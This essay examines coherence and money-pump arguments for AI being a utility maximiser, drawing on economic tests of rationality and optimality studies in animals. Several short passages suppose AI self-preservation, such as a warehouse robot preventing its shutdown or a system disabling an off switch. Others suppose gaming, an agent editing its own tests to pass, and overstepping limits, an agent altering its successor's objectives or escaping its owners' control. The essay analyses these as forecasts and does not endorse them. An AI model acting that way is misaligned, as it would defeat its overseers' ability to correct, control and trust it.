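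The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Such an agent gives up A+ only if it expects a later option, here B, that is not worse than A+. The rule could then make the agent act against its preferences only by forbidding an option better than B. But every forbidden option is worse than A+, so by transitivity B would be worse than A+ too, which it is not.

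Rohin Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one showing that if no cycle of swaps can make an agent lose money, its preferences are transitive in a certain sense. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can name a price for any swap, and therefore that its preferences are complete, as Shah acknowledged. He agreed with Thornley that coherence theorems alone are not enough to argue that AI is dangerous.

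Gustafsson objects that Thornley's rule gives an agent no reason to refuse A at the second step. The agent is then choosing between A and B, it does not prefer B, and it should no longer matter that it could once have had A+. He relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on how it got there. He also argues that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences.

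This objection is serious if the question is what rationality demands. But Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will *in fact* have complete preferences, and a system can follow a rule whether or not the rule is rational. Using the money pump to forecast AI behaviour would require showing that capable systems ignore their own history, and Gustafsson's principle does not show that.

Rules that depend on history have practical drawbacks. The agent must keep a record of everything it has turned down, and a copy that lost the record would be open to the pump again. If the album burns after you have given up A+ for it, and someone then offers you A or nothing, a strict reading of the rule says you must take nothing. An agent in an unpredictable world would need exceptions, which a clever trader might exploit. The rule also gradually removes the gaps in preference it was meant to protect.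 Once the agent has turned down A+ for B, it will consistently choose B over A, just as if it preferred B.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, find that examples like the egg one need not pose any problem for rational choice, so you may not be confused or need to sort out your preferences. They suggest that there may be a problem only if the preferences are complete. In the egg example, if you were indifferent between A+ and B and also between B and A, transitivity would make you indifferent between A+ and A, but you prefer A+ because of the extra dollar.

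### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, capable agents might remain exploitable. Bales reconstructs an argument that they won't, based on how companies are likely to develop AI. Companies will work hard to make systems competent, keep the most capable and discard the rest. If exploitability makes systems less competent, this process should eliminate it.

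*AI prediction case study 5* gives several reasons to doubt this argument. An agent that others could exploit in theory may rarely meet anyone who does so. Becoming fully coherent takes more computation than any real agent has, so real agents can get only some of the benefit. Becoming more coherent may also be risky, because a utility maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that wrote down its values incompletely could lose some of them for good, so one with a limited understanding of itself might reasonably leave its preferences as they are.

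Omohundro accepts that rivals in a market or in nature put pressure only on the weaknesses they currently exploit. He expects a machine that can rewrite itself to go further, looking for every possible weakness and removing those that would not take too many resources to fix. But fixing a weakness that nobody will ever exploit wastes resources, so an agent that avoids waste might leave it.

Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. He adds that a powerful machine may still look coherent to us, because its remaining mistakes could be too subtle for humans to notice. This is a good reason not to count on outwitting such a machine, but it helps us less in predicting what the machine will do. We may fail to find a trade that it would accept at a loss and still not know its goals, just as someone who can't beat a chess program may not know how it would act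 outside chess.

### Markets and committees

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that many real systems resist money pumps without having a single utility function. One example is a committee that changes its plans only when at least one member gains and no member objects. No series of such changes can return the committee to its original plan, because some member would have to end up better off under the same plan. But when members disagree about A and B, the committee has no preference between them, so its preferences are incomplete. Markets behave similarly, since both sides must agree to a trade. Wentworth thinks that even individual people may be more like markets than like utility maximisers.

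Such a committee follows a simpler rule than Thornley's, which is to swap only for something it prefers to what it has. Thornley points out a drawback. Suppose the committee has A, and someone offers it B, with a chance to exchange B for A+ afterwards. It refuses B and keeps A, although it could have had A+. (Thornley's rule allows the agent to take B and go on to A+, but does not oblige it to.)

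Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made failures like this the centre of his answer, which he wrote up as a dialogue based on a conversation with Wentworth. In one example, a market consists of Alice and Bob, and an outsider offers it two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes one offer and Bob vetoes the other. If they accepted both, Alice would be 2 peppers better off and Bob would be no worse off. Soares expects intelligent traders to notice this, accept both, and have Alice give Bob a pepper, so that each gains one.

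He thinks they could manage even without side payments. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the outsider offers Alice $1,000,000 at a cost of $1 to Bob, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains about $500,000 on average, but they get nothing if each keeps a veto and uses it selfishly.

Wentworth answered that a pancreas and a thalamus will never make a bargain like that, and that the world is full of systems that avoid money pumps but miss sure gains. Soares agreed about today's systems, but he expects dangerously powerful AI systems to be different because they will seek the resources and find a way to get them.

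For Soares's forecast to come true, the intelligent members of a group must also be able to make binding agreements and must settle how to divide what they gain. He admits that their utility functions alone do not determine a fair division. Companies and governments full of clever people often fail at both tasks. These tasks might be easier for an AI whose parts can inspect one another, but this depends on how engineers build it.

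### Grace's case for a tendency

Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but argues that it may still make some behaviour more likely, which is enough to matter for a forecast.

She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. If the program's choices come from a liking for good memberships and a liking for money, which it weighs differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is so even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes the sequence ideal.

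So Grace takes preferences to be something inside the agent, not merely a summary of its choices. To show that this makes sense, she compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace also guesses that such changes will leave the agent wanting much the same things as before but wasting less, so that it pursues them more effectively, like a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or to start twitching. She presents this as plausible but doesn't claim to prove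 it.

The pressure towards coherence could come from several places, and it would not work the same way in each.

AI Impacts lists what an agent would need to correct conflicting preferences. It must be able to detect the conflict, expect losses large enough to be worth preventing, have the power to change its preferences, and regard the loss as a reason to change them. An agent that paid three cents to end up where it started could instead conclude that the loss was fine, since it approved of every step. An agent with cyclic preferences also has to decide which preference to give up, with no settled preferences to guide it.

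Training can remove wasteful behaviour even if the agent never notices it. A programming assistant that keeps changing a setting back and forth finishes fewer tasks, so training tends to favour versions that don't do this. But training responds only to failures that affect the score. A system could keep circular preferences between three kinds of poem indefinitely if nobody scored its choices between them.

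**Human design.** People who own an AI also lose when it makes choices that conflict with theirs. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You have good reason to fix it. But you want an AI that agrees with you, which is not the same as an AI that is coherent by itself. If you want it to accept being switched off, you will try to build that in, and a system that pursued its goals more forcefully might be what you were trying to avoid.

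Grace doesn't claim that any of these pressures is strong. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described. But engineers have built computers that quickly did things evolution took far longer to achieve, so humans' slow progress towards consistency may be a poor guide to how quickly AI systems would become consistent.

### Preferences about the future and about the course of action

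A money pump harms an agent only if the agent cares about what the pump takes. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up back where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used a similar distinction to question forecasts about AI. An agent may have preferences over future states, such as how the world will be next Friday. It may also have preferences over the course of action, including what it does and what happens along the way. Money-pump arguments usually involve preferences over future states, but an agent can satisfy the axioms with either kind.

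Suppose one warehouse robot wants only for every parcel to have left by Friday, while another wants to follow the manager's instructions all week. If the manager decides on Wednesday to switch them both off, the first robot has a reason to prevent this if it can, but the second doesn't. The manager also can't use the second robot as a money pump by sending it from bay 1 to bay 2, then to bay 3 and back to bay 1. The trip uses up its battery, but the robot still gets what it wants, which is to follow the instructions.

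Byrnes thinks that AI systems need preferences about the future. To invent a new battery, a system has to steer events towards a working battery, and a system that only liked carrying out the steps of research would probably not produce one. He hopes to combine these preferences with others, such as a preference that humans remain in control throughout.

Human control is difficult to weigh against a system's other goals. If the system places a large but limited value on human control, some sufficiently attractive future will outweigh it. If human control always takes priority, the system violates the continuity axiom and might spend all its resources on removing ever smaller risks of losing it. Designers would have to find a balance that still holds as the system becomes more capable. But the coherence argument gives no reason to think that such a system is impossible, or that it would lose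 money to anyone.

### Whether utility theory predicts anything about minds

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated these questions in a series of written conversations. They disagreed partly about evidence. Ngo wanted to know which facts about minds utility theory had predicted in advance, rather than redescribed after people already knew them.

Yudkowsky's strongest claim was that many separate pieces of mathematics converge on utility, and on no other structure of its kind. He compared the theorems to a dozen spotlights pointing at the same place, and summed them up as "a plan lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence". He thought that Ngo could not fully grasp the idea by reading about it and would have to work through a few dozen exercises, such as taking an agent whose choices supposedly break the theory and finding a way to pump money out of it.

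These exercises do imply that anyone who looks hard enough will find a losing trade that an agent breaking the axioms would accept. But we can't infer from this how many capable minds will obey the axioms. Thornley's agent with the egg and the album is also a possible counterexample, because its preferences are incomplete but it refuses the trade that would cost it a dollar. The number of theorems is less impressive if they share assumptions. Several of them assume complete preferences, so their agreement is no evidence that capable agents have such preferences.

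In a discussion of coherence arguments, Ngo compared utility to the health points (HP) in a video game. A doctor might usefully score patients this way when deciding whom to treat first. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver "with the most HP possible" would make no progress, because a liver works through cells, tissues and chemical pathways, which health points do not describe. Ngo thinks that people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake. In his view, they should ask about concepts, instincts and desires, and what each of these does in a mind.

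Another participant replied that proving doctors must use something like health points would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that a score could help doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. But he objected to using the score to work out what is inside the patient.

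## Tests of utility maximisation in people and markets

Economists seldom know what a shopper is thinking, so they needed a test of utility maximisation that uses only prices and purchases. The test assumes that the list of goods is fixed and that more of each good is always better.

Suppose apples cost £2 a kilo and rice costs £1, and a buyer takes 4 kilos of apples and 1 of rice, for £9. A week later the prices have swapped, and the same buyer takes 1 kilo of apples and 5 of rice, for £11. In the first week, the second basket would have cost £7, so the buyer could have had it and another kilo of apples for the same £9. The first basket must therefore have more utility than the second. But in the second week the first basket would have cost £6, and by the same reasoning the second basket must have more utility than the first. No utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

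The general form of this test is the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the basket in the buyer's i-th purchase and p<sub>i</sub> the prices at the time. The buyer directly reveals a preference for x<sub>i</sub> over x<sub>j</sub> if x<sub>j</sub> was affordable when they bought x<sub>i</sub>:

p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>

A chain of such comparisons also counts as revealing a preference for the first basket over the last. GARP requires that a buyer who reveals a preference for x<sub>i</sub> over x<sub>j</sub> never buys x<sub>j</sub> when x<sub>i</sub> is strictly cheaper.

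In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it. (A concave function is one with no increasing returns, so that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either.) His proof shows how to build the function. Suppose our buyer had instead taken 7 kilos of apples and 2 of rice in the second week, again for £11. That basket would have cost £16 in the first week, so the conflict disappears. For *a* kilos of apples and *r* of rice, we can then define

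U(a, r) = the smaller of 2a + r − 9 and a + 2r − 5

Any basket the buyer could afford in the first week has 2a + r ≤ 9, so its utility is at most 0, and the buyer's basket reaches that maximum. In the second week the maximum is 6, and the buyer's basket reaches it again. Many other functions fit these two purchases equally well, so passing the test supports a restricted version of the representation claim but is little help in predicting what the buyer will do next.

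Real shoppers make mistakes, so Afriat also proposed an index of how far someone's choices are from consistent. We shrink every budget by the same fraction until no conflict remains. In the original example, once the budgets fall just below 7/9 of their size, the first week's £9 becomes less than £7 and no longer covers the second basket. The index is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78, on a scale where a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

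### Experiments with budgets

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, gave this test to 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each person made 50 decisions on how to divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account, picked at random. One decision might offer 100 tokens in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture such as 40 in the first and 30 in the second. Putting about 33 in each guaranteed a payout of about 33 tokens. If the accounts were equally likely to pay, putting everything in the first gave 50 tokens on average but a 50% chance of nothing.

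The average index was 0.954, and 60 of the 93 people scored above 0.95. Luck doesn't explain these scores, because when Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who picked points at random, the average was 0.60 and none scored above 0.95. With only ten decisions each, however, a fifth of the random choosers would have satisfied GARP perfectly, so random choice could easily be mistaken for rationality in an experiment that short.

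A person can satisfy GARP without maximising *expected* utility. When the prices were close, some participants always bought almost equal amounts in both accounts, although standard expected utility theory predicts that they would buy at least slightly more of the cheaper one if both were equally likely to pay. One of them also put everything in the cheaper account whenever the prices were far apart. Each habit alone is consistent with expected utility, but the two require different attitudes to risk. Choi and colleagues found that over half of the participants gave significant extra weight to the worse of the two possible results, while expected utility described the rest fairly well.

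The Berkeley participants were mostly students in a laboratory. Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a 25-decision version online with 1,182 Dutch adults (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013; journal version 2014). The average index was lower, at 0.881. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, the better educated 2.6 points higher than the less educated, men 2.4 points higher than women, and the young 5.1 points higher than the old.

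Households also had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and occupation. Controlling for past income as well hardly changed the figure. This is some evidence that inconsistency costs money, as the money-pump argument assumes. But people who take care over an online survey may also take care over their pensions, in which case making their choices more consistent would not by itself make them richer.

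The same study shows that consistency is a weak requirement. Somebody who always puts every token in the first account scores a perfect 1, because they maximise the number of tokens in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so this person often buys the more expensive of two equally good chances. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in the same account. To detect this kind of waste, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice to each person's data, with the accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about money should treat the two versions alike. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733 on this stricter test, which, unlike GARP alone, requires an assumption about what people want.

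### Where people depart from expected utility

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simple variation on Allais's pair of choices. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% of the same group preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first preference requires

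u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

The second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), which is the same inequality reversed. At least 45% of the group must have made both choices. The money was imaginary, so some participants may not have thought hard about their answers.

Kahneman and Tversky found a different kind of violation in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. A theory can accommodate Allais's choices by letting people weigh probabilities oddly, but no function of the number of survivors can explain why the wording matters.

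People vary widely around these averages. In a 1994 experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme, which Choi and colleagues describe, expected utility theory fitted the choices of almost 40% of participants as well as competing theories did, and violations became rarer with repetition.

The economist John List studied the effect of practice outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave people one of two collectibles at random and then offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing did not make people value it more, about half should have swapped. In results published in 2003, fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors swapped, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. The difference could be due to selection, if people who cling to their possessions don't become dealers. List therefore ran another experiment to separate selection from experience, and found that trading experience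 itself reduced the effect of ownership.

Experience does not remove every anomaly. In a 2005 study with Michael Haigh, List found that professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade still made Allais's inconsistent choices, though less often than students. A dealer swaps cards every day and soon notices a bad deal, but few people face Allais's pair of gambles often enough to learn from the results.

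### Orderly markets without optimisers

Economists often defend utility maximisation by pointing to markets rather than individuals. For example, people buy less of most things when the price goes up (the *law of demand*). In 1962 Gary Becker showed that buyers who choose at random also obey this law, on average.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a proof in a few lines. A buyer with income I spends a random fraction α of it on one good, which has price p, and the rest on another. The buyer gets αI/p units of the first good. If the average of α is ᾱ, then

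average quantity = ᾱI / p

If the buyer has £60 and spends on average half of it on the good, they buy an average of 30 units when the price is £1 and 15 when it is £2. Doubling the price halves average purchases whatever the probabilities of spending different fractions, as long as those probabilities stay the same when prices change.

Somebody who maximised the utility function x<sup>ᾱ</sup>y<sup>1−ᾱ</sup>, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods, would buy these average quantities, so the averages satisfy GARP. But all 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated violated GARP at least once. A group's average purchases can therefore be consistent with utility maximisation even when no member's purchases are.

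Becker argues that budgets explain what economists had attributed to preferences. When the price of onions rises, people can afford fewer onions, however they choose. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), points out that Becker treats producers in a similar way. Higher prices allow more methods of production to break even, and firms that keep losing money have to close, so supply rises with price even if nobody maximises profit. Shalizi infers that these regularities depend on institutions such as budgets and bankruptcy, and that different institutions might produce a different economics. He also notes a problem for economists who infer people's welfare from their purchases, since a random buyer's purchases don't reveal what is good for the buyer.

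Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in the same year. As Econlib recounts, he argued that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone merely accepts the going price, so at least some people must act purposefully. Becker's proof takes prices as given and doesn't explain how the market arrives at them.

Gode and Sunder (1993) studied prices directly by simulating an auction with random traders. In a *continuous double auction*, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Economists measure the auction's efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest gain possible. Suppose two buyers value an item at £10 and £6, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of £2 and £8. The largest possible gain is £8, which comes from a single trade between the £10 buyer and the £2 seller. If instead the £6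 buyer trades with the £2 seller and the £10 buyer with the £8 seller, the total gain is £4 + £2 = £6, and the efficiency is 75%.

Gode and Sunder's traders had no memory and no strategy. In one version, buyers bid random amounts up to the item's value to them, and sellers asked random amounts above their costs. Efficiency was close to 100%, about as high as when business students traded in the same markets. Without these limits, random traders averaged about 78%, because they often made trades that destroyed value. The limits also mean that the people who gain most from trading tend to win, since a buyer who values the item at £10 can bid £9 but one who values it at £6 cannot.

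Gode and Sunder described the limits as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose them. An auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they don't have. But to stop them from bidding more than an item is worth to them, the auctioneer would have to find out what it is worth to each person and confiscate any cash they hold beyond that amount. The limits are a rule that the traders themselves follow, never to accept a loss.

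They also deny that the prices settle down. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that learned from past trades which offers others were likely to accept, then chose the offer with the best expected gain. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results but finds that they depend heavily on an unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules.

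These objections seem right, but refusing to trade at a loss is far less demanding than maximising utility. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) takes a more measured position than the 1993 paper, arguing that only some market outcomes are sensitive to how intelligent the traders are. On Gjerstad and Shachat's figures, steady prices are one such outcome. Under suitable rules, a high total gain requires only that traders refuse losses.

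### Judging the "as if" defence

Friedman thought it enough that firms and people behave as if they maximised something. Becker's result weakens this defence, because the law of demand is equally good evidence that people behave as if they chose at random. Maximisers and random buyers behave alike in a shop only because both have to pay, so we can tell them apart when goods are free. Suppose a farmer lets people take up to 100 kilos of apples for free. A maximiser who always prefers more apples takes all 100 kilos, while someone who picks an amount at random takes 50 on average.

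*Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2009) examines experiments that test whether utility maximisation or random choice better explains what consumers buy. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, which surveys six such experiments, calls the "as if" defence "weak" in several senses and argues that it has made the experiments worse. Beating random choice is also a low standard. The Berkeley participants did so easily, but so would someone who followed a simple rule such as "always hold equal amounts".

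In 2010, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer extended the criticism to behavioural economists, who study how real people depart from the standard model. They complained that many behavioural economists keep the maximiser and add psychological parameters until it fits the data, without checking whether anybody does the calculation. They preferred to look for the procedures that people use. Gigerenzer's favourite example is a fielder running to catch a ball. Experiments suggest that many fielders keep their eyes on the ball and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, although we could also say that they act as if they calculate where the ball will land. Both descriptions fit the fact that good fielders catch the ball, but only the second implies that a fielder could point to the landing place in advance.

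Berg and Gigerenzer also said that economists had almost no evidence that people who violate the axioms end up poorer, unhealthier or less happy. The Dutch study has since provided some evidence of this, at least for wealth.

One possible answer to the critics is that economic theory was never about individual minds. Ross argues in *The Economic Agent* that the "agent" in modern economics is a theoretical construct, a point to which economists attach a utility function, and need not correspond to a person. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson set out to derive preferences from total demand and took no professional interest in what happens in people's minds. On this view, Kahneman and Tversky's experiments do not refute the theory, because a market can behave like an economic agent even if the people in it don't.

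This is a reasonable defence of economics, but it makes the theory harder to apply to AI. If its successes are at the level of markets, they are not evidence about any single decision-maker, and forecasts like Omohundro's concern what a single machine would do. Economists have good reason to trust the "as if" model when predicting how large groups respond to prices under the constraints of budgets and competition. A forecast about a machine that escapes its owners' control assumes that such constraints have failed.

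### From shoppers to AI agents

Economic models of choice usually take several things for granted, and they hold for AI agents to very different extents.

Participants in Berkeley chose from a fixed set of options, the points on a line that the experimenters had drawn. A chess program also has fixed options, but an agent that can write software and send emails has to think of its own. Two such agents with the same utility function may act quite differently because one thinks of a plan that the other misses.

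Tests of utility maximisation assume that the observer knows what the goods are. When an AI assistant prefers one draft of a letter to another, it may be responding to the letter's accuracy, its length or the likelihood that the user will approve. If we leave the relevant feature off our list of goods, the assistant may look inconsistent when it is not, or we may find a utility function that fits its choices for the wrong reason.

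The test assumes that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. Choi and colleagues note that a hidden influence on someone's preferences does no harm if it stays constant, but can produce violations if it changes. An AI model fits this assumption better than people do in one way, since its developers can freeze its parameters and it does not get tired or hungry. But users can give the same model opposite goals by changing a line of its instructions. The assumption is therefore safer for one model under one set of instructions than for a model in general.

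Competition removes those who do badly. This partly holds for AI systems, but, as with money pumps, competition acts only on failures that cause someone a loss. The pressure would also be weaker on a system so far ahead that it had no serious rivals, which is the kind of system that most concerns writers on AI safety.

AI systems may get far more practice than List's dealers did at tasks that developers can score automatically. A system's first real opportunity to disable an off switch would be less familiar. Developers can rehearse it in simulation, but they cannot be sure that the system will behave the same way when the opportunity is real.

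Finally, the model assumes that the agent cannot change itself or its surroundings. A shopper cannot change the prices on the shelves, and Becker's proof would not cover a shopper who could print money. But an AI agent told to make a program pass its tests may be able to edit the tests, and one that helps to train its successor may be able to alter the successor's objectives. For these agents, the assumption holds only to the extent that the developers' restrictions prevent such changes.

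In 2015 Parkes and Wellman suggested that economic theory may prove more relevant to artificial agents than to people, because the machines may come closer to its assumptions about rationality. They called a perfectly rational artificial agent *machina economicus*. Their argument is strongest for agents whose designers write down a utility function and an algorithm for maximising it. These designers can ensure that the agent treats "200 saved" and "400 dead", of 600 people at risk, as the same outcome, which no one has managed to do for people in general.

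Naudé adds that developers choose which AI agents to build, so an economist is less likely to meet one that violates the theory. He also cites a study by Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy, who modelled image-recognition networks as utility maximisers for which gathering information reduces utility. With this model they predicted the performance of 200 networks with over 94% accuracy, without retraining them. This supports the prediction claim, though only for systems whose sole choice is which label to give a picture.

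Naudé expects AI agents to remain limited by the computation available to them, and thinks expected utility theory suits them only in "small worlds", where somebody can specify the possible outcomes in advance. A program that bids for advertising space operates in a small world. It has few options, a known good, a fixed goal and millions of similar auctions to learn from, and it probably fits the economic model better than any human bidder. No designer wrote down a utility function for systems that learn from human writing, so experiments are needed to find out whether they pass the tests that people fail.

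## Tests of optimality in animals and brains

Biologists have a good idea of what an animal's utility function should measure, even though nobody wrote one down: *fitness*, the number of surviving offspring the animal leaves. Animals with more surviving offspring pass on more of their genes, so natural selection tends to spread behaviour that increases fitness. A biologist can therefore work out which behaviour would maximise fitness, then check whether the animal does it.

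### How long a dung fly should mate

Yellow dung flies gather on fresh cow dung, where the females lay their eggs. A male copulates with a female for about 36 minutes on average, then guards her while she lays. Most females arrive already carrying sperm from earlier males. The longer the new male continues, the more of this sperm he displaces and the more eggs he fertilises. But each extra minute gains him less than the one before and leaves him less time to look for another female.

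Geoff Parker began to study this trade-off as a student in the 1960s. He irradiated some males so that their sperm still fertilised eggs but the eggs did not hatch. When a female had mated with one irradiated male and one normal male, he could work out how many eggs each had fertilised from the share that hatched. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls that the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs on average.

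The *marginal value theorem*, which Eric Charnov published in 1976 for animals that feed on patches of food, gives the best time to stop. Let g(t) be the number of eggs a male fertilises by copulating for t minutes, and let s be the time he spends searching and guarding for each mating. His rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

This rate is highest when g′(t) = R(t), so the male should stop when another minute would gain him no more than he averages per minute over the whole cycle.

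Suppose that a female carries 50 eggs, that g(t) = 50(1 − e<sup>−0.06t</sup>), and that searching and guarding take 150 minutes. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.)

| Minutes copulating | Eggs fertilised | Length of cycle in minutes | Eggs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.9 | 170 | 0.206 |
| 36 | 44.2 | 186 | 0.238 |
| 42 | 46.0 | 192 | 0.239 |
| 80 | 49.6 | 230 | 0.216 |

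The best time here is 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the theorem also predicts 42 minutes from measurements of real flies, fairly close to the 36 minutes they actually take. In our example, a male that stops at 36 minutes loses less than 1% of his rate of gain, so the gap is little evidence against the theorem. But any time between 28 and 65 minutes gives a rate within 5% of the best, so one average close to the prediction is not strong evidence for it either.

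The way the time varies between males is a harder test. If c is the rate at which a male displaces his rivals' sperm (0.06 in the example), the best time satisfies

e<sup>ct</sup> = 1 + cs + ct

So ct, which determines the share of eggs he fertilises, depends only on cs. A male that displaces sperm twice as fast and needs half as long to find and guard a female should copulate for half as long and fertilise the same share. Large males transfer sperm faster and spend less time between matings. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that large males also copulate for less time, and that the last male fertilises about 89% of the eggs whatever his size.

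Very small males stopped much sooner than an early model predicted. That model assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs. Studies of female anatomy and experiments with isotope-labelled sperm showed that the sperm first enters another chamber, and that the female's own movements then carry it into storage. When Simmons, Parker and others added this to the model, it fitted males of every natural size.

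This is good evidence for the prediction claim, because a simple quantity, eggs per minute, predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. However, it gives no evidence that flies calculate. Simmons and colleagues suggest that a male may judge how many eggs a female has left by how swollen her abdomen is. A fly that follows such cues is like the chess machine that looks up its moves in a table, though natural selection set the fly's responses.

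### Models adjusted until they fit

Biologists can also rescue a failed model without learning anything. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of doing this habitually. Spandrels are the triangular spaces left over when a dome rests on round arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the arches were there to make room for them. Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide*, believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

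They criticise biologists for dividing an animal into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some purpose. If a trait looks poorly designed, biologists call it a compromise with some other trait, so that even its faults count as part of the best overall design. If a proposed purpose turns out to be wrong, they look for another.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but less and less on later occasions. Barash's explanation was that a male has more to lose from a rival before his mate lays than after. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned to recognise the dummy, which Barash could have checked by showing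 it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate. These researchers suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, and concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

Pierce and Ollason (1987) made similar complaints about optimal foraging theory, the branch of biology from which the marginal value theorem comes. They found faults in its logic and evidence but did not doubt evolution itself.

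John Maynard Smith, who helped bring game theory into biology, answered such critics by saying that biologists who use these models take it for granted that animals are optimal and test only their other assumptions, such as what the animal can do and what it gains by doing it. When a prediction fails, they learn that one of these other assumptions is wrong. This happened with the small dung flies, where the failed prediction pointed to a mistake about anatomy that other experiments then confirmed.

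Not every repair has such support. A male dung fly that could recognise virgins, which carry no rival sperm, should mate with them for about 11 minutes and with other females for about 42. Real males spend the same time with both. Perhaps they cannot tell the difference, which would matter little because only about 3% of the females that arrive at the dung are virgins. But the female may also influence how long mating lasts. In experiments, copulations last about 10% longer when there is no dung nearby. Simmons and colleagues describe one set of assumptions that predicts longer copulations in this case and another that predicts shorter ones. Until someone establishes which assumptions hold, the model can fit either result.

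Maynard Smith's answer also has a drawback, because a biologist who never counts a failed prediction against optimality cannot count a successful one in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the belief about nature that most traits are locally optimal from commitments about how to do science, and his answer is a defence of the latter.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) thinks no trait is ever truly at its optimum, but that biologists notice patterns more easily when they picture an organism as an agent with a goal. For example, a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as an agent itself or as part of a larger agent, the body. The cell and the body have the same genetic interests, so both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and he sees no need to choose between them. This is reasonable if the claim is only that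 the descriptions predict behaviour, but someone who wants to know whether the cell evaluates outcomes will have to look inside it.

### What natural selection optimises

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. According to Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Okasha thinks the first is often justified but the second often causes confusion. He finds no general theoretical reason to believe that selection maximises fitness.

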